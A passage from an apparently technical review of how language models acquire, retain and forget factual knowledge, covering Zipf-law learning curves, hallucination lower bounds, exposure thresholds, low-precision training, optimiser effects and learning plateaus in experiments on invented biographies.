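A power law fitted the first thousand words even though the theory gives none for s = 1, so fitted curves need cautious interpretation. The breakdown at the end is partly an artefact of the short sample, because English has many words that this text never uses. The test used measured word frequencies with an idealised learner, so it does not show that a neural network would follow the same curve.

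It is unclear whether facts form a finite list in any useful sense. People are born, companies open and courts decide cases every day, so the list grows while developers collect text. The supply of the rarest kinds of fact may never run out.

### Forgetting and the ceiling on recall

Hutter's learner never forgets, so given enough data its recall approaches 100%. Novikov's general model drops this assumption. When a fact comes up, a learner that does not know it masters it with probability w, and a learner that knows it loses it with probability u. Frequency-weighted recall after D mentions is then

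L(D) = w/(w + u) · [1 − Σ p_i (1 − p_i(w + u))^D]

With w = 1 and u = 0, this is one minus Hutter's sum. With w = 0.3 and u = 0.1, recall levels off at 75% however much text the learner reads, because at that point the learner loses facts as fast as it masters them. Under Zipf's law, recall still approaches the ceiling with slope (s − 1)/s.

This version has every fact level off at the same recall, because a fact is at risk only when it comes up. A neural network can also lose a fact while it trains on something else. Novikov's underlying equation allows for that too. If each mention of anything carries a small probability v of erasing a given fact, the long-run chance that the learner knows a fact of frequency p is

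p·w / (p·w + v)

A fact with frequency v/w is eventually known half the time, and a fact a tenth as common about 9% of the time. More text from the same source does not raise these fractions, because it adds forgetting as well as exposures. Rare facts would then stay mostly unknown however long training continued, while common ones would almost always be known.

Novikov proves that without forgetting, the learning curve never falls as long as the mix of text stays the same. So if a model recalls a fact at one point in training but not later, that indicates either forgetting or a change in the mix.

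A smooth power-law curve is much weaker evidence that fact frequencies cause it. Novikov derives the same exponent as Hutter, and points out that researchers had also found it in studies of debugging, assembly and repair work. A mixture of learners that each improve exponentially at different rates also gives a power law, as does gradient descent on some problems with no rare items. To show that fact frequencies cause the curve, researchers have to track facts of known frequency.

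### Estimating the unseen mass from facts seen once

In practice nobody knows the true frequency of every fact, so nobody can compute Hutter's sum directly. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, needs only a count of monofacts, and its link with the learning curve is exact. Fact i appears exactly once in D mentions with probability D·p_i·(1 − p_i)^(D−1). Adding this up over all facts and dividing by D gives

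Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(D−1)

which is Hutter's error after D − 1 mentions. The share of mentions that are monofacts is therefore, on average, a point on the learning curve.

In the three-tier world, about 34 common, 2,911 uncommon and 2,000 rare facts appear exactly once in a corpus of 10,000 mentions. These facts make up 49.4% of mentions, the same as the unseen mass in the table. Kalai and Vempala cite results showing that the estimate's error shrinks roughly as 1/√D whatever the distribution. However, if a program fails to recognise that two differently worded sentences state the same fact, it will count two facts seen once, and the estimate will be too high.

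### A floor on false answers

A model that never saw a fact in training can abstain or guess. Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns calibrated models that generate statements without a prompt. Calibration here requires only that, among all statements the model generates with the same probability, that probability matches their average real frequency. A calibrated model must give some probability to statements absent from its training data, because real text contains new facts. It has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

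With probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, their simplest bound is

false statements ≥ share of mentions seen once − miscalibration − 300·(facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny for large corpora and for kinds of fact with many plausible wrong versions, such as who ate what, where and when.

The proof assumes that documents are independent draws from a world that does not change, that each states at most one fact, and that none states a falsehood. It also assumes that true statements are a tiny fraction of plausible ones. The most important assumption, called regularity, is that after training every unread statement is equally likely to be true. This fails when facts follow habits. If someone eats the same lunch every day, for example, a model can predict tomorrow's. Kalai and Vempala relax regularity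 somewhat, which weakens the bound. They also argue that replacing the idealisations with more realistic conditions, such as text that contains errors, would tend to make the model do worse.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replaced calibration with a simpler condition, that the model "innovates", meaning it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Under the sparsity and regularity assumptions, such a model almost certainly produces some false statements, at a rate tied to how much it innovates. More training text alone cannot remove them if the model continues to innovate. A model can avoid false statements entirely only by repeating what it has read, which would also rule out discoveries such as the new materials that the models of Uzunoglu and colleagues found.

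Miscalibration lowers the floor on false statements, and Miao and Kearns induced it deliberately. They fine-tuned small models on invented biographies, then repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage to make the models overconfident about them. In T5-Small, false statements fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition cut them by 8 to 10%.

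Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They call the share of training examples whose question appears only once, with a real answer, the singleton rate. For questions with one correct answer that follows no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate of any model after pretraining is at least

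singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln D)/√D − δ

again with 99% probability. Here δ measures one narrow kind of miscalibration, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small: if a model's confident answers were systematically too probable or too improbable, rescaling them would lower the loss. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005. The third is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm can come close to this floor, so a much higher one is impossible in general.

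They illustrate the theorem with a case in which 20% of birthday facts appear once and the model gets at least 20% of them wrong. The formula, however, divides the number of facts that appear once by the number of training examples, not by the number of distinct facts. On the endless Zipf list with s = 1.23 and a billion mentions, monofacts are 81% of distinct facts but only about 2% of mentions. The floor on the error rate would therefore be near 2% for questions that follow the training frequencies. The theorem gives no floor for questions sampled evenly across the facts, because it assumes that training and test questions have the same distribution.

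Kalai and colleagues stress that the floor applies only to base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. A model can avoid errors by declining to answer. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. It isn't calibrated in the required sense, since it doesn't imitate the text it learned from, but this would matter to few users.

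They attribute models' continued guessing to the way developers score them. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Only one of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

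Abstaining does not improve recall. A model that says "I don't know" about every fact it has not seen is at the same point on Hutter's curve as one that invents an answer each time. To abstain well, a model must also detect which facts it lacks, including some it has seen. The theorem gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear twice or more, but a model that needs 100 exposures to learn a fact also fails on those that appear fewer than 100 times. In the billion-mention example, this threshold raises the unrecalled mass from about 2% to about 6%.

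## How many exposures a fact needs

Hutter's learner retains a fact after one exposure, but real models need more. The threshold τ in the formula (D/τ)^(1/s) has to be measured experimentally, and experiments do not give a single value. A language model learns a little from each exposure to a fact and then forgets part of it, so the number of exposures it needs depends on their spacing and wording and on how the model is trained.

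### A jump, then a decay

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used invented facts to track how a model learns a fact from its first exposure. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, they had GPT-4 write 120 passages about made-up subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from copies saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted the passages into the original training text. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times word for word at intervals of 100 steps, and forty appeared ten times with a new paraphrase each time. Training then continued without the passages for 1,500 steps.

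After each step, Chang and colleagues measured the model's log probability for the final words of 15 test sentences per passage. Five came straight from the passage, five reworded it, and five could be completed only by combining several of its statements.

The log probability rose sharply after each exposure and then fell until the next one. The rise took several steps because the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, carries over part of each batch's influence to later steps. Each jump began from a higher level than the one before, so the gains accumulated. The first exposure gave the largest jump, and the later jumps were about equal. The copied sentences gained most, the reworded ones less, and the ones that combined statements least.

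The larger model gained more from each exposure, but copies trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than copies trained on 170 billion, even when Chang and colleagues gave all of them the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Over this range, then, a model recalls more facts late in training because it has been trained on more facts more often, not because it learns more from each exposure.

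The decay follows a simple rule. Let R(t) be the share of the total gain that survives t steps after the last exposure. Then

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, a was about 0.25 for passages repeated word for word, measured on the copied sentences. Chang and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 fits the other numbers. Every tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure therefore removes about a quarter of the original gain, so the model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. They call this a power law, but a straight line against the logarithm of time is logarithmic decay.

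### The count or the interval

Extending that line to R = 0 suggests that the same model loses all of the gain about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, after the last exposure. Chang and colleagues infer that if exposures to a fact come further apart than this "learnability threshold", the model forgets each one before the next and never learns the fact, however long it trains.

The frequency cutoff τ/D falls as developers add text, but a cutoff set by the interval between exposures stays fixed, as in Novikov's model of forgetting. An interval of 105 billion tokens would mean about 310 evenly spaced exposures in a pretraining run of 33 trillion tokens.

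That figure is only a rough guide, because it extends the line to about 17 times the 1,500 steps that Chang and colleagues observed, and the decay may flatten out. It also depends on the training settings. With batches 16 times smaller, the gain ran out after roughly 3 billion tokens, at 11,000 steps instead of 25,000. Chang and colleagues measured probabilities and did not check whether the models would give the right answer.

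Most other experiments cannot distinguish the two kinds of threshold. They vary the number of exposures within a run of fixed length, so a fact with few exposures also has long gaps between them.

### Measured thresholds

The cleanest measurement of thresholds comes from *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), a study of low-precision training. Lu and Zhang trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six facts about one person, one per sentence, and drew the wording of each sentence from five templates. They divided the people evenly into nine groups. Each person's biography appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, depending on the group, spread through training. They assigned names and facts at random, so the groups differed only in exposure. To test recall, they gave the model a sentence that stopped just before the answer and checked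 whether its top prediction was the answer's first token.

When biographies of 20,000 people made up 7.2% of a billion tokens of educational web pages, the models rarely learned facts that they had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. When the models trained only on biographies, recall by the end of training rose most steeply at just two to four exposures. One possible reason is that those models had nothing else to learn.

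Lu and Zhang controlled the exact number of exposures, yet recall in web text rose gradually over a tenfold range. If all facts shared one threshold, recall would have jumped from zero to 100% at that threshold. The gradual rise implies that some facts need several times as many exposures as others, so a single τ is an average across facts.

These numbers come from models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Chang and colleagues found that larger models gain more per exposure, so the thresholds for larger models may be lower. But Lu and Zhang tested recall with a template that had appeared in training, and answering a question in unfamiliar words might take more exposures.

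### Low precision raises the threshold

Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, and some now use 4-bit numbers (FP4) for most of the arithmetic because it is faster. They usually judge the result by validation loss, the average loss on text held out from training. Lu and Zhang trained the same models with a 16-bit format, BF16, and with emulated lower-precision formats, including Nvidia's 4-bit NVFP4. They defined the exposure multiplier as the number of exposures a low-precision model needs to reach a given recall, divided by the number the BF16 model needs, and averaged it over recall levels from 20% to 80%.

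| Format and training text | Exposure multiplier after equal training | Exposure multiplier at equal validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (FP8), biographies only | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4), biographies only | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| 4-bit (MXFP4), biographies only | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4), biographies in web text | 1.52 | 1.22 |

A multiplier of 1.52 means that a fact which took 50 exposures at 16 bits takes 76 with NVFP4. Yet the NVFP4 models' final validation losses were only about 0.5% higher than the 16-bit models' on biographies and 2% higher on web text. Some of the increase in exposures comes from rounding errors when the finished model answers. When Lu and Zhang ran the finished models at 16 bits, the NVFP4 multipliers fell to 1.26 for biographies and 1.30 for web text, so most of the increase on biographies, and more than half on web text, arose during training. The multipliers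 at equal validation loss are less certain. For NVFP4, some other ways of scoring recall gave uncertainty ranges that included 1, which would mean no extra exposures were needed.

The damage barely shows in the loss because the loss weights each fact by how often it appears. With nine groups of equal size, the people seen 256 times supply half of all the answer tokens, and both models recall those facts. Lu and Zhang measured how much NVFP4 raised the loss on the answers. The increase was 0.67 to 0.85 for facts seen one to four times and at most 0.07 for facts seen 32 times or more. It averaged 0.32 with every fact weighted equally and 0.04 with facts weighted by frequency. The template words that every biography repeats dilute the difference further. The validation set for the web-text models contained no biographies, as in ordinary practice, where nobody checks the held-out text for particular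 rare facts.

Suppose fact frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent s = 1.23 and the number of facts is unlimited. If the number of exposures a fact needs, τ, is multiplied by 1.52, the model recalls about 29% fewer facts, but the probability mass of the facts it can't recall rises by only 8%.

Methods that narrow the gap in loss between 4-bit and higher-precision training do less for rare facts. Lu and Zhang adapted Nvidia's published recipe for 4-bit training, which keeps the last layers at higher precision. On biographies, it closed 60% of this gap but removed only 42% of the extra exposures needed. Switching to 16 bits for the last fifth of training did not help rare facts that the model had seen only before the switch. Rare facts that appeared only after the switch still had about half of their deficit, perhaps because the 4-bit model had been slower to form the circuits that all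 recall depends on.

### Frequent facts forgotten, rare ones learned

Researchers cannot set the frequencies of facts in natural text, so they count mentions and compare models. Christoph and colleagues trained eight models on about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using four designs, each at roughly 200 million and 400 million parameters. They wrote a full sentence for each possible answer and counted a model as correct if it gave the true sentence the highest probability. On facts with fewer than 1,024 counted mentions, accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 32.7%, and the larger version of each design beat the smaller by 2.4 to 3.7 points. On more frequent facts, accuracy ranged from 79.4% to 88.7%, and size made no consistent difference. For example, the larger Llama model scored 3.3 points below the smaller one.

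The ordering by size fits Christoph and colleagues' conclusion that models differ mainly on rare facts, but the models' scores differ by more points on frequent facts. The frequent-fact scores are also noisy, because the overall accuracies imply that only about 3% of the questions concerned frequent facts.

They also fitted a curve for the chance that a model recalls a fact with x counted mentions:

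recall(x) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^b

Here b, which measures how efficiently a model learns, ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. For the best model, the larger Llama, the formula gives 12% at zero mentions, 34% at ten, 49% at 100 and 62% at 1,000. The slope is much gentler than in the controlled biographies, and no threshold is visible. Errors in counting mentions blur the curve, and a model can score on a multiple-choice test with partial knowledge. The formula underestimates recall of the most frequent facts, on which the same model scored 85%.

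Gottesman and colleagues tracked learning and forgetting within a single training run. Every 20,000 steps, they tested a one-billion-parameter model, trained on their annotated Wikipedia, on questions about subjects of varying popularity. For each interval, they counted the passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The model learned 8% of the facts with 1 to 10 such passages. It forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000, so a high count does not guarantee that a fact stays learned. Learning and forgetting were both more common among frequent facts. Forgetting was more common partly because the model knew more of the frequent facts, and it can only forget what it knows.

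The model learned the most in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. Learning about people's religions peaked earlier than learning about countries.

Gottesman and colleagues found almost the reverse of Christoph's result on model size. Increasing size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved accuracy on facts with at least 100 shared passages but made little difference for rarer ones. The results disagree partly because a fact with 500 mentions counts as rare in Christoph's comparison and as frequent in Gottesman's. The tests also differ, and a model may be able to pick the right answer from a list without being able to produce it.

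All of these comparisons are correlations, but in *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the training text. They identified facts that OLMo 2 models first got right after a particular stretch of pretraining, then repeated that stretch without the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the text. Accuracy on the facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Removing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer stopped the learning completely, which required replacing 17% to 44% of the text. Moving documents that mentioned both to an earlier point in pretraining made the models learn the facts earlier, though not all of them.

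Some of the surviving accuracy probably comes from exposures before the repeated stretch, since gains accumulate. Documents that name only one of the fact's two entities, such as a page about Dante that mentions "his native city" without naming Florence, may also contribute.

### Why wording counts

Gottesman and colleagues also found that, among facts mentioned more than ten times, those their model got right came slightly more often from passages that named both the subject and the answer instead of using pronouns or descriptions. The difference was largest for the most frequent facts. This suggests that two facts with the same count may have had quite different amounts of useful exposure.

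Variety of wording has a clearer effect. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, each exposure raised log probability more when the passage was repeated word for word than when it was paraphrased, but the gain faded faster. A thousand steps after the last exposure, the two gains were about equal. Repetition left a wide gap in log probability between test sentences copied from the passage and reworded ones, while paraphrasing almost closed it. The faster fading did not appear consistently in the smaller model or in runs with a constant learning rate, so the evidence for it is limited.

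In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can use what it has learned. They taught invented facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled, to Qwen3, an already pretrained open model. One method repeated the same statement in two fixed formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, question-answer pairs, and consequences of the fact. They then asked the model new questions, some of which required applying the fact or combining it with other knowledge.

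After training on a single fact, models trained by repetition often stated the fact without answering the question. Counting such answers as correct raised their score by 26 to 28 points, compared with 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples. Training on repetition for longer did not consistently improve the models' use of the fact. Varied examples that only restated the fact or asked for it closed most of the gap.

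O'Neill and colleagues then taught one model twenty facts in sequence. At the end, it correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen if they had taught every fact by repetition, and 46% if they had used varied examples. The model's recall of an earlier fact depended on how they taught the later ones. When they taught ten later facts with varied examples, the model correctly answered 44% to 48% of the questions about the earlier fact, regardless of how they had taught it. When they taught the later facts by repetition, it correctly answered 8% to 9%.

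Forgetting was rarely total. Facts taught by repetition on which the model failed every question still kept a median of 69% of their original gain in log probability. A fact the model can't recall can therefore still be partly learned when the model next sees it. O'Neill and colleagues taught facts one at a time to a finished model, which causes more forgetting than pretraining, where every batch mixes many subjects. The exact percentages probably won't hold in pretraining, but Chang and colleagues also saw an advantage from varied wording there.

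Counts of fact mentions don't distinguish exact copies from paraphrases. Ten copies of one web page add ten mentions, but they probably help a model learn the fact less than ten pages that each state it in different words.

### How the optimiser treats rare items

The exposure threshold also depends on the optimiser. In plain gradient descent, each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the average loss changes with that parameter. An item that makes up a thousandth of the text contributes a thousandth of the average loss, so its contribution to the gradient is also small.

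Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a deliberately simple case. Each item k has frequency p_k and one parameter, whose distance from its ideal value is w_k. After t steps of size η,

w_k(t) = (1 − η·p_k)^t · w_k(0)

A larger learning rate η would help the model learn rare facts faster, but once η exceeds 1/p₁, where p₁ is the frequency of the most common fact, learning that fact becomes unstable. At that limit, the most common fact reaches its ideal value in one step, while under Zipf's law with s = 1, the thousandth most common needs about 1,000 steps to cover 63% of the distance. Common facts therefore limit how much a model can gain from each exposure to a rare one.

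Sign descent uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount, so the step size doesn't depend on p_k. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, has a similar effect. It divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, which makes the steps for rare and common items more equal.

Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text. A basic form of gradient descent barely reduced the loss on rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. To check that frequency was the cause, they reproduced the effect with images. They took a standard set of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images per digit, and added about 10,000 artificial classes with five images each, so that rare classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam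 learned both halves. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped gradient descent. Gradient descent can also fit imbalanced data quickly if the examples are so different that learning one does not affect the others. Kunstner and colleagues say that other properties of the data or the models probably also contribute to Adam's lead.

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analyzed a model that predicts each word from the previous one alone, with word frequencies that follow Zipf's law. When the Zipf exponent s is 1, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a low error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while for sign descent it grows only as the square root. At typical vocabulary sizes, sign descent is therefore roughly 100 times faster.

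For s above 1, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to

(1/ε)^(s/(s−1))

where ε is the remaining share of the initial error. Turned around, the error falls as the number of steps to the power −(s − 1)/s, which is the slope of Hutter's learning curve. The two agree because gradient descent learns an item of frequency p after a number of steps proportional to 1/p, just as Hutter's learner first meets it after about 1/p mentions. Sign descent scales worse than gradient descent in this regime. Scholarly concepts, with s = 1.23, fall on that side of the line, so its advantage for words may not extend to facts.

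A rare fact can have a common word, such as "Florence", as its answer, and a model spreads each fact over many parameters that other facts also use. Adam adjusts parameters one by one, so it cannot equalise the learning of whole facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compared optimisers using biographies of more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies followed a power law. Models trained with gradient descent with momentum, Adam or a newer optimiser called Muon all learned the people who appeared often almost perfectly. On rare people, gradient descent struggled, Adam did better, and Muon did best.

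Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. If a matrix stores facts as a sum of separate patterns, one per fact, each fact's frequency determines the strength of its pattern in the gradient. Muon sets all these strengths to the same value before updating the matrix. Wang and colleagues prove that this makes a simplified one-layer model learn common and rare facts almost equally well. Adam achieves this only when different facts use different parameters. When facts share parameters, a model trained with Adam can learn some facts far less well than others, similar to one trained with gradient descent.

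Adam's rescaling also helps explain why 4-bit training needs more exposures. Rounding adds random error to the gradients, which makes them look larger, so Adam takes smaller steps. Lu and Zhang calculate that if the error is as large as the gradient's own random variation, each exposure counts for about 71% of a normal one. The error also makes each step less accurate. When they added artificial noise at twice the level that NVFP4 produces, this inaccuracy accounted for about two thirds of the extra exposures needed. Raising the learning rate did not reduce these extra exposures, because it enlarges the noise along with the signal.

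## The plateau before a model can recall any facts

Chang and colleagues measured the gain from each exposure in models that were well into pretraining. At the start of training, a model may gain almost nothing from each exposure, because it has not yet learned to look up a fact by its subject's name. Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people and found that recall stayed near zero for a long time before it started to rise. They call this flat stretch a plateau.

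### The biographies and the baseline

Zucchet and colleagues' standard model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. They trained it for 16,000 steps on biographies of 64,000 people. Each step used 128 newly written biographies, so each person came up about 32 times. A biography had six sentences in random order, each naming the person and giving one attribute. Each attribute had 25 possible wordings, and for each person the researchers set aside five for testing.

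Every sentence gives the name and the kind of attribute before the value, so the loss on the value measures what the model has learned about that person. A model that has learned nothing about individuals can still learn which values are possible. The 100 majors are equally likely, so its best possible loss on a major is ln 100, or 4.6. Its best average loss over the six attributes is about 6.8. Zucchet and colleagues call this the "no knowledge" baseline, and a model can get below it only by learning about particular people.

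### Three phases

In a short first phase, the loss falls to the baseline as the model learns general statistics, for example that a major rather than a city follows "holds a degree in". In the second phase, the loss stays at the baseline and accuracy stays near zero. In the third phase, the loss falls below the baseline and the model starts to name the right values.

Gaps in frequency between common and rare facts can also stall a learning curve, but every person in this experiment was equally common. Hutter's learner, which remembers everything after seeing it once, would have had no plateau. After 500 steps it would have seen about 63% of the people and recalled all their attributes.

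When Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of people from 4,000 to 256,000, the plateau lengthened almost in proportion. Each person had therefore appeared roughly the same number of times when the plateau ended, whatever the population size. The researchers take this as support for a statistical explanation, that a model needs several biographies of the same person to discover that the values belong to that person. The alternative explanation is that the parameters start near a point where the loss is almost flat in every direction, so training moves them slowly.

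The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network without attention. Other researchers have found similar stages. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports a long plateau in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained on invented biographies, whether each person had one biography or five. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports similar stages in a simpler task with pairs of sources and targets.

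As a side effect of leaving the plateau, the model begins to give confident wrong answers about people it has not seen. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 people who were not in the training text, and its loss on them rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau ended. Ideally, the loss would have stayed at the baseline, since the model could only guess about these people. The model was less confident about them than about the people it had trained on, so its confidence partly indicates which facts it lacks.

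### The circuit that forms during the plateau

Attention lets a transformer use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Previous research on trained models had traced how attention and the other layers work together to recall a fact. The first attention layer combines the tokens of a name, such as "Dante" and "Alighieri", at the last of them. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then act like a lookup table that maps the name to stored facts about the person. A late attention layer picks out the attribute needed to complete the sentence and carries it to the position where the model predicts the answer. Researchers call a group of parts that work together in this way a circuit.

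Zucchet and colleagues argue that the model also needs this circuit to learn. When the model gets "Florence" wrong, the training algorithm passes the error back along the connections that attention has made. If attention is spread over the whole sentence, most of the error reaches words such as "was" and "born", and little reaches the name. The lookup table then barely changes, so the model learns almost nothing about Dante from one more biography of him.

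To test this, they trained a reference model and saved copies of it at several steps. They then trained a new model from the same starting parameters but replaced its attention patterns with those of a saved copy throughout training. If attention holds learning back, a new model with good attention patterns should have no plateau, and it had none when the patterns came from a copy saved after the plateau. Patterns from later copies generally made the new model learn faster, and most of the improvement came from copies saved during the plateau.

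The exceptions were the attention patterns copied from steps 500 and 1,000, which were worse for learning than those of an untrained model. Early in training, the model learns which values go with which kind of attribute, so it attends to words like "degree" and neglects the name. Attention to the name then rises throughout the plateau. The part of the circuit that gathers the tokens of a name forms much earlier, within a few hundred steps, perhaps because these biographies repeat names so often.

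Wang, Shang and colleagues explain the plateau by word frequency. Words like "degree" appear in many people's biographies and each name in only a few, so a model learns what the common words predict well before it learns what the names predict. Answers to sentences with the same wording were more alike in a copy of their model from the plateau than in a copy from after it, as expected if the model was ignoring the names during the plateau. This agrees with the attention patterns at steps 500 and 1,000. But in the patching experiment, the plateau disappeared even though names were still much rarer than words like "degree". The rarity of names therefore seems to delay learning mainly by drawing the model's attention away from them.

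Once the circuit exists, the model can use it for people who were not in its earlier training data. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on one group of people after another, it learned later groups more easily but quickly forgot the earlier ones. When they trained a finished model on new people, its attention patterns barely changed, so they looked for the cause of the forgetting in the feed-forward layers. A tiny network with no attention, trained on 8,192 key-value pairs, forgot in much the same way.

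### Common people shorten the plateau, rare people finish late

If every fact uses the same circuit, a model could learn that circuit from a few people who appear often and then use it for everyone else. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making how often each person appeared follow Zipf's law, with an exponent s between 0, where everyone is equally common, and 1. The table shows how s changes the expected number of biographies per person in a run with 64,000 people and 16,000 steps.

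| Exponent s | Most common person | Median person | Rarest person | Share of biographies about the 1,000 most common people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 1,600 | 25 | 19 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 9,900 | 20 | 13 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 50,000 | 12 | 7 | 37% |
| 1 | 176,000 | 5 | 3 | 64% |

With 16,000 training steps, the plateau was shortest when s was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. It was longer at higher values, probably because the model overfitted to the few people who dominated the text. The estimate is coarse because the tested values of s were 0.2 apart.

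The model with the shortest plateau does not always recall the most facts at the end of training. After the plateau, it still has to learn each person separately, and it learns the rarest people last. At s = 0.8, the rarest person appears 7 times instead of 32. So although the most common people determine the length of the plateau, the model's learning time after it depends on the rarest. The value of s that gave the lowest final loss rose as Zucchet and colleagues added people or cut the number of training steps, because the plateau then took up more of the run.

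In Lu and Zhang's experiments, models learned about frequently mentioned people first and rarely mentioned people later. The gap in recall between the 4-bit and 16-bit models was widest where recall was rising fastest. In the runs on biographies alone, the gap first appeared a fifth of the way through training, among people who would be seen 256 times in the full run and had been seen about 50 times by then. By the middle of training, it was widest for people seen 16 to 32 times in the full run, and by the end, for those seen two to four times.

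Smith and colleagues estimated s = 1.23 for scholarly concepts, which is above the best range in the biography experiments. But the best s rose with the number of people, and natural text contains far more facts than the experiments did, so the estimate does not show that natural text is too unequal for efficient learning.

### Celebrities

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already found that frequent people can help a model with rare ones. They trained a model for hundreds of passes on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one biography each, and it could complete them almost perfectly. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, but it got only 9.7% right when asked the same questions about the other half. A model trained on five differently worded biographies per person got 96.6% right.

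The model with one biography per person had stored the facts in a form it could not use. Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. The classifiers could read the employer, for example, only just before the text stated it. The model had apparently linked the employer to the birth date and university that always came before it, so it could not find the employer from the person's name alone. In models trained on varied biographies, the classifiers could read all six attributes right after the name.

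They next added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and asked the model about the people with only one. Accuracy rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and from 10.0% to 76.3% in a second data set with more natural biographies written by a language model. Those people's biographies were the same as before, and the extra training on questions covered only celebrities. The classifiers showed that the model now linked these people's attributes more directly to their names.

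Zucchet and colleagues got a similar benefit from making some people up to 16 times as common as the rest, and they think their plateau explains part of the celebrity effect. But the two experiments measure different things. Zucchet and colleagues' model saw a new wording every time, so frequent people only sped up its learning. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, facts about people with only one biography would have remained unusable with more training, because every repetition used the same text.

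The benefit also depends on the form of the text. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities with text from Wikipedia and books, the model's English improved, but it still could not answer the questions.

### Starting with fewer people

The data that shortens the plateau differs from the data that speeds up learning afterwards, so Zucchet and colleagues changed the data during training. In their warm-up schedule, the model first trains on biographies of a subset of people, then on everyone's. Within each stage, all the people included appear equally often. A thousand steps cover 128,000 biographies, which is 16 per person for a subset of 8,000 people but only two per person for 64,000.

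The schedule helped most when there were many people and the model had only just begun to learn them. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, the warmed-up model recalled 94.9% of the attributes. Leaving people out altogether did not work as well. A model trained on only 83,000 people from start to finish recalled 97.7% of their attributes, which is only 63.3% of the attributes of all 128,000. The best warm-up settings were at the edge of the range tested, so a longer warm-up might have done even better.

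### Why repetition speeds up learning

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) used a simpler task in a follow-up study, *The emergence of sparse attention*, to work out how long a plateau lasts. The model receives T random tokens, each a list of d numbers, and only the last token determines the answer. The model has to learn which token matters and how to turn it into the answer. At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the last token gets only 1/T of it.

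Let w measure how far the model's weights have moved towards the correct ones, and let a be the extra attention score of the last token. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

dw/dt = (1 + a) / (T√d)

da/dt = w / (T√d)

At the start, the weights w grow in proportion to time, but attention a grows only with the square of time, since it can increase only once w has. Each then speeds up the other, and after a long flat stretch the loss drops sharply. The plateau's length is roughly proportional to T√d, and in simulations it grew as T^0.99 and d^0.49.

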